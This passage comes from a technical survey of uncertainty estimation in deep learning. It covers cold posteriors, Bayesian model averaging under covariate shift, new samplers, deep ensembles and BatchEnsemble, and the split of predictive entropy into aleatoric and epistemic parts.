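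Data augmentation adds flipped and cropped copies of the training images. These give a network more evidence than the original images alone, but the likelihood still counts each image once. Lowering the temperature may compensate for this. Izmailov and colleagues tested the idea by running Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
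|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped only with data augmentation, whichever kind of normalisation the network used. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely an artifact of augmentation and that good performance doesn't require cold posteriors. The first conclusion fits the table better than the second, because the best result combines augmentation with a cold posterior. Augmentation also can't explain why cooling helped Wenzel and colleagues on film reviews, since they didn't use it there. The two groups disagree on that task, because Izmailov and colleagues got the best accuracy and likelihood at T = 1 with HMC.

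Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the benchmarks' labels are unusually reliable because their makers discard images on which people disagree. If three people independently label a photograph "cat" and the model gives that label probability p, the likelihood should be p³ instead of p, which is equivalent to counting the example three times. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation can explain only part of the cold posterior effect.

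**A poor prior.** Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from their standard Gaussian prior and found that each one assigned most of the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is a strange assumption to make before seeing any data. But changing the variance of the prior did not remove the cold posterior effect. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, priors based on data seem to reduce the effect in smaller models, but the effect increases in larger ones.

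*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone, so no single one is necessary. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a condition that they may share. It shows theoretically that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data too loosely. Cooling then helps because it gives the data more weight. Many variational methods similarly multiply the KL term by a factor below 1.

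### Why exact averaging can fail on corrupted images

The study's most surprising result, shown in the last column of the HMC table, is that HMC was 6 points less accurate than the deep ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and no better than a single network. On clean images, HMC was more than 5 points more accurate than a single network, but with the strongest pixelation its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network.

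*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are always black, which is encoded as zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. Its posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and every sampled network has a random value for that weight.

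Suppose fog raises 100 of these pixels to a brightness of 1, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The input to each hidden unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. Averaging over many networks doesn't cancel the effect, because the units are non-linear. For example, a ReLU unit whose input was zero without the fog has an average output of 0.40 with it. In a conventionally trained network, weight decay has pushed the unused weights to zero, so the fog on those pixels has no effect. A deep ensemble averages such networks, so it is protected too. This protection comes mainly from weight decay, without which the unused weights would stay at their random starting values.

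More uncertainty might seem appropriate for an unfamiliar input, but the digit is still legible, and a good classifier should ignore the border.

The same argument applies to any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal brightness, only the sum of their weights affects the fit. The difference between the weights keeps its prior spread, which affects predictions when noise makes the pixels differ. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to MNIST images along different directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the conventional one. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. For convolutional layers, the relations that matter are those within small patches of the image.

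As a remedy, they also proposed a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on several shifts, especially added noise, but a single network remained better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Cooling the posterior improved results on some kinds of noise but worsened them on other corruptions, and the average barely changed.

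### What the prior decides

The data determine the posterior only where they constrain the weights, and the prior determines the rest, which makes a prior hard to test. In the HMC study, the choice of prior made little difference to accuracy on ordinary film reviews, which was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. A wide range of prior variances also worked well. But on foggy or brightened MNIST digits, a convolutional network with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

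A similar problem arises when several rules fit the training data, as in the earlier example where every cat sits on a sofa. The posterior weights the ears rule and the sofa rule by their prior probabilities. The usual prior over network weights may give the sofa rule much more weight, in which case the exact Bayesian average will assign a high probability to "cat" for a dog on a sofa.

Some AI safety researchers hope that Bayesian methods will make systems cautious in unfamiliar situations. Critics reply that a posterior built on the ordinary network prior should behave much like a large ensemble and contain the same false patterns. The HMC results partly support the critics, since the ensemble's predictions were fairly close to the HMC reference on ordinary images. On corrupted images, however, agreement fell to 79%, and the ensemble did better than the reference. Exact inference would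 be more useful with a prior that favours the rules we want, but nobody has a general method for writing one.

### Faster samplers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has greatly reduced the computation needed for sampling in small networks. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) first trains several networks separately and then starts a sampler from each. The training finds different good solutions, and the samplers explore the region around each one. The sampler, microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo, moves through weight space at a constant speed while the slope of the posterior and a little noise change its direction. It tunes the step size to keep the error in the total energy small, instead of using an acceptance step.

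Each chain takes a fixed 60,000 steps, or 120,000 gradient calculations. The standard alternative, a self-tuning form of HMC called NUTS, often needs about 1.1 million gradient calculations. On the largest of six tabular datasets, sampling took 20 minutes instead of 153, on top of 12 minutes to train the networks. The new method saved no time on the smallest. It had a better likelihood than both the plain ensemble and the NUTS version on all six datasets.

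The improvement over plain ensembles varied more on images and text. With a network of about 62,000 weights on pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.5%. One text model did not improve on the film reviews. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 95.6% to 97.0%. However, the individual networks there averaged only 91.6%, well below the 98% that ordinary training reached with Blundell and colleagues' larger networks, so part of the gain may come from improving weak networks.

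The largest network had about 106,000 weights, and every step used the full training set. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the sampler to small batches. It proves that, with infinitely small steps, batch noise does not bias the samples if it is equally strong in every direction. Real batch noise is uneven, which does bias them. On one ten-dimensional test distribution, the normalised squared error was 0.003 with even noise and 0.502 with correlated noise. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise cut the error with correlated noise to 0.055, compared with 0.189 for SGLD. The correction did not help on another distribution, where the noise varied from place to place and the error was 0.048 without it and 0.052 with it.

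Neither advance changes the prior. The 2025 method gives every weight the same standard Gaussian prior by default, so weights attached to dead pixels will still take random values if it samples accurately. Sommer and colleagues leave other priors to future work.

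## Deep ensembles and the choice between methods

To build a deep ensemble, researchers train the same network several times from different random starts and average the predictions. They are not trying to sample from the posterior, and they need no special optimiser and no prior beyond ordinary weight decay. Yet most researchers now use deep ensembles as the standard for judging other uncertainty methods.

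### How to build one

People had long used ensembles to make networks more accurate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed them as a way to estimate uncertainty. For a classifier, the procedure is:

1. Give M copies of a network different random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
2. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with a proper scoring rule such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the loss. Shuffle the examples differently for each copy.
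3. Run every copy on a new input and average the softmax probabilities.
4. To measure disagreement, add up the KL divergences of the individual predictions from the average.

In the example from the first section, three networks gave "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.55, which average 0.84. If the remaining probability goes to "dog", their disagreement is 0.48 nats. It would be zero if all three gave 0.84. Dividing this disagreement by the number of networks gives the mutual information, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty.

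Ensembles of decision trees often train each tree on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the networks worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments. The original deep ensembles procedure also trained on slightly altered inputs that raise the loss, but this step is optional.

On ImageNet, one network had an error rate of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. An ensemble of five had 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten had 18.7% and 0.789, so most of the improvement came from the first five networks. Members can also agree on unfamiliar inputs. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to networks trained on digits, the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

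### What averaging does to the scores

The averaged prediction always has a Brier score at least as good as the members' average score. If the photograph above shows a cat, the three networks score 0.0002, 0.0008 and 0.405, which average 0.135, while the averaged prediction scores 0.051. The difference of 0.084 equals the variance of the predicted probabilities, summed over the two classes. If the photograph shows a dog, all the scores are worse, but the difference is still 0.084.

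Averaging the members' predictions does not always improve calibration. The ensemble's confidence is never higher than its members' average confidence, and it is lower whenever they favour different classes, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Averaging therefore improves calibration when the members are overconfident, but an ensemble of well-calibrated members tends to be underconfident.

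In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) confirmed that ensembling does not necessarily improve calibration. They recommend applying temperature scaling after averaging the members' probabilities, which we can do by treating the logarithms of the averages as logits. With little training data, this could halve the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ordinary ensemble.

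### Why separate runs reach different modes

Networks with the same design and training data can make different predictions when trained separately. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared such networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Networks from different runs disagreed much more often than checkpoints saved during one run, which mostly agreed with one another. The weights from two runs were also almost orthogonal, but this alone means little, because swapping hidden units changes the weights without changing the outputs.

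The likely reason is that the loss has many low regions, and gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. Shuffling the examples also added variety, but the starting weights mattered more. The loss rises in the middle of a straight line between two trained networks. Curved paths of low loss connect them, but the predictions change along those paths.

Fort and colleagues then sampled networks around a single trained solution. The table gives the average disagreement among five CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data.

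| Source of the five networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Points within one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Sampling further from the solution increases disagreement but lowers accuracy. At a given accuracy, separate runs disagreed more than samples from any of these methods or dropout, and the gap widened on harder datasets. The Gaussians were fitted to recent training steps as a substitute for variational inference, so the experiment did not test a network trained that way. A cyclical sampler designed to visit several modes also produced less variety than separate runs.

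Separate training runs are still far from independent. Two networks with 90% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on about 19% of CIFAR-10 images, but Fort and colleagues found that real pairs disagree less often than that. Ensemble members therefore share some errors, which averaging can't remove.

### The 2019 comparison under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles with other methods on images, text, advertising data and DNA.

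| Training data | Shifted data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Rotated or displaced digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 corruptions at 5 intensities | House numbers |
| ImageNet | The same 16 corruptions | – |
| Messages from 10 newsgroups | Messages from 10 other newsgroups | Sentences from a large text collection |
| 37 million records of ad clicks | Random replacement of category values | – |
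| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | – | DNA from 60 other classes |

They tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. They applied temperature scaling only to single networks.

Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the corruption grew, but the ensembles stayed the most accurate. The next table summarises ECE over all 80 combinations of corruption and intensity.

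| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
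| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its ECE rose sharply under stronger corruption. It was still better than no correction on both image datasets. On the ad-click data, however, it raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3% and worsened the Brier score.

Other methods matched or beat the ensembles in some tests. Dropout was about as well calibrated as the ensembles on moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and it had a better Brier score on ad clicks once more than 60% of the category values were random. On MNIST, variational inference was the least accurate method on clean digits but the best under strong shift. The researchers found it hard to get working on ImageNet, so results on MNIST are a poor guide to larger problems.

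Even the best method could be badly overconfident. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar DNA, fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with at least 90% confidence were right. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed a similar protocol with an 18-layer network and found the same pattern. At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10, the ensemble had an ECE of 20.6%, compared with 32.3% for a single network.

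### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and combines their predictions only because we don't yet know which. An ensemble combines the models themselves, which may work better when none of them is true.

Suppose one model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. After 55 heads and 45 tails, Bayes' rule favours the first model by 9^10 (about 3.5 billion) to one. The Bayesian average therefore predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.9, while an equal-weight average gives the correct 0.5.

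Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov took the opposite view in 2020, arguing that a Bayesian method should aim to approximate the posterior predictive, and that a few networks from different modes can do this better than many similar samples from one mode. Their method, MultiSWAG, applies SWAG to several separately trained networks. Their view has some support, since a deep ensemble came closer to the near-exact reference than mean-field variational inference did.

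Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found a difference between ensembles and a posterior. They measured an ensemble's uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and split it into the members' average uncertainty and the variance between members. For the three networks above, the ensemble's uncertainty of 0.269 is the sum of an average uncertainty of 0.185 and a variance of 0.084.

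If an ensemble's members were samples from the posterior, the variance of their predictions should be higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, even where the members' average uncertainty is the same. In 13 ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the variance at a given average uncertainty was nearly the same for both kinds of image. Abe and colleagues conclude that we should not treat the members as true posterior samples, though they take no side on whether ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. Training more members would not make the ensemble match the posterior, because it only brings the prediction closer to the average over all possible training runs.

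### Would one larger network do as well?

Deep ensembles seem to perform well compared with other ways of averaging networks. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) scored each method by the number of separately trained networks needed to match its test performance. A method that averages 50 samples but performs only as well as two separate networks would score 2. On ordinary test images, many sophisticated methods matched only a few networks.

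The advantage of an ensemble over a single larger network is less clear. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. They also improved predictions on mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the first set and 0.76 on the second.

They then compared ensembles with many single networks. An ensemble's accuracy, NLL and Brier score on shifted images were about what we would expect from a single network with the same score on ordinary images. Mixing architectures in one ensemble did not change this.

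Ovadia and colleagues had seemed to rule out this explanation in 2019, when they doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the number of weights, and their ensemble had ten times as many weights as a single network. Abe and colleagues also chose single networks that already matched the ensemble on ordinary images. The two results suggest that a well-chosen larger network can replace an ensemble, but widening a network may not be enough.

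Most of the shifted images in the 2022 study still belonged to the training classes, so the study doesn't show whether a larger network would also match an ensemble at flagging images outside those classes, such as a bicycle. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve an existing design. The members of an ensemble can also be trained in parallel.

### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, saves memory by sharing most weights. Each layer has one weight matrix W, and each member i has two short vectors, r_i and s_i. The member's own weights are

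W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. This amounts to rescaling the layer's inputs by s_i and its outputs by r_i. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need 1,008,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The hardware can process all the members in one batch, although the amount of arithmetic still grows with their number.

Zamyatin and colleagues trained the method on CIFAR-10 and found that it behaved much like a single network.

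| Measure | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| ECE | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| ECE at the highest corruption level | 32.3% | 30.8% | 25.1% | 20.6% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 89.3% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| Disagreement on house numbers | – | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.277 |

In a smaller test on MNIST, the members made almost identical predictions even on unfamiliar images, and their weights had a cosine similarity close to 1. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to a deep ensemble, but this is true of any method with fewer free parameters, so their experiments are the stronger evidence. They trained their networks for 75 passes through the data, whereas the original study used larger networks, trained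 them for 250 to 375 passes and reported better results.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, got more favourable results on tabular data and time series, where BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles. In one test, they held out extreme values of two features in Californian housing data for testing. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had a root mean squared error of about 0.18, compared with 0.54 for a single network.

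The variance between members was 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The squared error was only about 0.03 for both, so more disagreement was not better here. Whether BatchEnsemble's members differ usefully seems to depend on the task and the training, so it is worth measuring their disagreement before relying on it.

### Choosing a method

The maximum softmax probability and temperature scaling are still the methods to try first. If the data are likely to shift, a deep ensemble is the strongest general option, but developers should compare it with a larger single network that uses the same compute. For flagging unfamiliar inputs, Gillis and Trappenberg also give top ratings to some methods that measure distance or density in a single network's features.

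The table compares the methods covered so far. Costs are relative to one ordinary network.

| Method | Extra training cost | Extra test cost | What it captures | Main sign of failure | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax and logit scores | None | Almost none | Which answers are doubtful; sometimes unfamiliarity | High confidence on unfamiliar inputs | Always, as a baseline |
| ODIN | Tuning on unfamiliar images | A gradient calculation and a second pass | Unfamiliarity | Results change with the tuning images | Good examples of likely unfamiliar inputs exist |
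| Mahalanobis distance | One pass over the training data | Small | Distance from the training classes | Poor ranking of errors on familiar inputs | Flagging unfamiliar inputs |
| Temperature scaling | Seconds, plus held-out data | None | Average over- or underconfidence | ECE rises on shifted data | Use resembles the held-out data |
| Vector or matrix scaling, isotonic regression | Small, plus more held-out data | None | Uneven calibration errors | Worse on test data than on tuning data | Held-out data are plentiful |
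| Label smoothing, focal loss | Almost none | None | Nothing new; they limit confidence | Best temperature falls below 1 | Retraining an overconfident network |
| Conformal prediction | One pass over held-out data | Almost none | A set with a chosen average coverage | Low coverage in some groups, or very large sets | A set of answers is useful |
| Variational inference | About 0–25% with IVON | One pass per sample | Spread around one solution | High training loss, or weights stuck at the prior | Training from scratch |
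| Last-layer Laplace | Seconds to minutes | Small | Uncertainty in the last layer | Confidence far below accuracy | The network is already trained |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network uses dropout | One pass per sample | Effect of removing units | Spread follows the dropout rate, not the data | A dropout network already exists |
| SWAG | Up to about double | One pass per sample, plus updates to batch normalisation | Movement around one solution | Sampled networks lose accuracy | Training can continue but not restart |
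| Langevin sampling | Long training runs | One pass per saved sample | Approximate posterior | Results change with the step size | Small networks |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Over 100,000 times in the CIFAR-10 study | One pass per saved sample | Posterior under the chosen prior | Chains disagree | Checking other methods |
| Deep ensemble of five | Four more training runs | Four more passes | Differences between modes | Members agree on wrong answers | Shift is likely and compute is available |
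| BatchEnsemble | Little memory, more arithmetic | Little memory, more arithmetic | Differences between rescaled copies | Members are almost identical | Memory is short and tests show real disagreement |

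## Separating noise in the data from ignorance in the model

An ensemble or an approximate posterior gives several predictions for each input, but their average doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from noise in the data or from missing knowledge. The standard way to separate the two is to compare the entropy of the averaged prediction with the entropies of the individual predictions. The calculation is simple, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the result.

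### Splitting the entropy

Suppose M networks give class k the probabilities p_1k to p_Mk, with average p̄_k. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k. It splits in three steps:

1. Write the first p̄_k as an average over the networks. This gives H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log p̄_k.
2. Replace log p̄_k with log p_mk − log(p_mk / p̄_k).
3. Collect the terms:

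H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄).

The average entropy of the networks' predictions is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty we would expect to remain if we knew which network was right. The average KL divergence is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, and is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we would learn, on average, about which network is right from seeing the true label. For a Bayesian posterior, we average over weights instead of networks.

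The table gives examples with two networks and two classes. It uses base-2 logarithms, so the unit is the bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss.

| Probabilities of "cat" | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

When both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.50, observing the label can't make either network more probable than the other, so the mutual information is zero. If they give 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the label "cat" makes the first network 99 times as probable as the second. The three networks from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.55, have a total uncertainty of 0.63 bits, of which 0.23 is mutual information.

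For regression, each network m predicts a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m², and the total variance is

(1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)².

If two networks predict temperatures of 18 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 4. Errors in training can blur this split. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the usual loss scales each example's gradient by its predicted variance. A network that assigns a high variance to examples it fits badly learns little from them, and its ignorance looks like noise in the data.

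### How an extra measurement turns noise into ignorance

Suppose a classifier tells cats from small dogs by weight alone, and half the 5 kg animals in a large training set are cats. Every well-trained network gives such an animal a probability of about 0.5 for "cat". The total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of this prediction, is about 1 bit. All of it is aleatoric, since weighing more animals would not reduce it.

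Suppose we add ear length as a second input, and it separates the two species perfectly. The training set includes it for only a handful of 5 kg animals, so networks can fit those few in different ways. For a new animal, one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives 0.01. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it are epistemic, and measuring more animals' ears would remove that part.

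The animal is the same in both cases, so neither label describes a property of the animal. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) follows Hüllermeier and Waegeman in defining the two kinds of uncertainty only relative to a set of possible inputs and outputs, a set of candidate models and a data distribution.

### Choosing which examples to label

The best-known use of mutual information is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011. It selects the unlabelled example with the highest mutual information to be labelled next. Total entropy is the same for all three rows of the table, but BALD would select the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

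*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) reports active learning experiments in which BALD did better than total entropy. The 2026 benchmark described in the first section found the opposite on two tabular datasets, so the advantage depends on the task. BALD also rewards learning about any uncertain weight, even one that hardly affects the predictions we care about. The paper notes that scores aimed at the predictions themselves can work even better.

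### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

Evidential and prior networks try to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one pass through a single network, by predicting a distribution over the class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_k for each class. The average probability of class k is

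α_k / (α_1 + … + α_K).

The sum of the parameters determines how concentrated the distribution is, and acts like a count of past observations. With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) make every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1 equally likely. Parameters of (50, 50) keep the probability near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In both cases the average probability is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.28 bits for (1, 1) and only 0.007 bits for (50, 50).

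The methods differ mainly in how they teach a network when to be unsure:

- **Evidential deep learning**, from 2018, averages the Brier score over the Dirichlet distribution and adds a penalty that pulls the distribution towards uniform.
- **Prior networks**, from the same year, also train on unfamiliar inputs, for which the target distribution is flat. They work well only if these inputs resemble the unfamiliar ones that the network meets in use.
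- **Posterior networks**, from 2020, avoid the need for unfamiliar examples by estimating how common an input's features are in the training data.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure epistemic uncertainty from the result. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 methods, which measure it by the sum of the parameters, the mutual information, a variance or the entropy of the predicted distribution.

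### Why the training loss doesn't teach uncertainty

Labels show how often cats occur, but no label shows how unsure a network ought to be. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that this is a serious problem, using repeated tosses of one coin. Let θ be the coin's unknown probability of heads, and suppose the learner predicts a distribution Q over θ, with mean m and variance v. For an outcome y of 1 (heads) or 0 (tails), the squared error averaged over Q is

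E_Q[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + v.

The variance can only add to the loss, so the best choice is always v = 0, whether the learner has seen ten tosses or a million. Minimizing the loss therefore means reporting no uncertainty about θ. The same holds for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and any other convex loss.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty, λ times the KL divergence of Q from a uniform distribution. If every example carries this penalty, the average loss is lowest when Q has a density proportional to

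exp(−(θ − f)² / λ),

where f is the observed share of heads. The variance of this distribution is about λ/2 when λ is small. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.07 however many tosses the learner has seen, so the developer's choice of λ determines the reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues prove that a λ above one bound stops the learner from ever becoming certain, while a λ below another bound makes it certain from the start. Their theorems leave open whether some value in between could work.

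They also simulated a fair coin. In the table, 0 means complete certainty about θ and 9.97 means a uniform distribution.

| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

These results confirm that λ has a large effect, but uncertainty doesn't stay constant as the tosses accumulate. From 100 tosses onwards, the entropy at λ = 0.1 falls by about 1.7 bits for every tenfold increase in tosses, as we would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset. A second coin, which landed heads 5% of the time, provides stronger evidence against the method. Its Bayesian posterior would be less than half as wide as the first coin's, but with 1,000 or more tosses the simulated uncertainty was nearly the same for both coins.

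Jürgens and colleagues extended the criticism to regression and count data. They specified a reference distribution that a method meant to measure epistemic uncertainty should estimate, and concluded from theory and experiments that evidential methods don't estimate it faithfully.

The main defence of these methods is that a score can rank inputs well even if its numerical value isn't meaningful. As Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge, most users only want to rank inputs, for instance to flag unfamiliar ones. In tests on ImageNet by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential and posterior networks were considerably better than other methods at telling right predictions from wrong ones. But they were also less accurate classifiers, and the advantage disappeared when the models being compared had to have similar accuracy.

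Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They find that evidential methods work more like detectors based on the energy score, and that any success in applications comes despite poor uncertainty estimates. They suggest improving these methods by also accounting for uncertainty in the model, which takes more computation and loses some of the appeal of a single pass.

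### Networks that measure distance from the training data

Other single-pass methods treat an input as unfamiliar if its features are far from those of the training data. This fails if the network maps a bicycle to the same features as a cat. Last-layer Laplace has the same weakness. SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, reduces the risk with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. In networks with skip connections, this helps keep the features of different inputs apart. The last layer then approximates a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features.

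Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses the same normalisation but keeps an ordinary softmax classifier. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. A low density under these Gaussians indicates an unfamiliar input, while high softmax entropy indicates an ambiguous one. DDU therefore calculates the two estimates separately instead of splitting one total.

The evidence on DDU conflicts. Gillis and Trappenberg rate it and two related methods as comparable to deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, based mainly on the paper that introduced DDU. Mucsányi and colleagues found it the worst of 18 methods at telling corrupted ImageNet images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 67.5%. The type of test may explain part of the difference. A slightly blurred photo of a cat still belongs to a training class, so its features may be close to those of other cat photos, while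 the features of a photo of something new may be further from those of the training images.

Results on small datasets are also poor predictors of results on larger ones. For nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the correlation between methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less.

### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information doesn't behave as a measure of ignorance should. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ. A uniform belief over θ, the usual way to represent knowing nothing, gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If we instead know that the coin always lands the same way, but not which way, the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum. So someone who has ruled out all but two values of θ gets a higher score for ignorance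 than someone who has ruled out none. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before the first toss, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum of 1 bit. Subtracting one from the other would leave no aleatoric uncertainty, even if the coin is fair. They suggest the difference between such ideal measures is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

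Bickford Smith and colleagues help explain the 0.28. If we start from the uniform belief and toss the coin once, the entropy of our belief about θ falls by the same 0.28 bits whether the coin lands heads or tails. Mutual information therefore correctly measures how much we will learn from the next toss.

It is much less reliable about the long run. Enough tosses will reduce the total uncertainty from 1 bit to 0 if the coin always lands heads, but will not reduce it at all if the coin is fair. 0.28 is the average reduction over all the values of θ we consider possible, and it may be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

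In simulations with simple models, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information tracked short-run learning about the parameters more closely than long-run changes in the predictions. This may be why BALD is useful even though it can estimate reducible uncertainty badly. Active learning acquires labels one or a few at a time, so the short run matters more. The researchers do not claim that the pattern holds in every setting.

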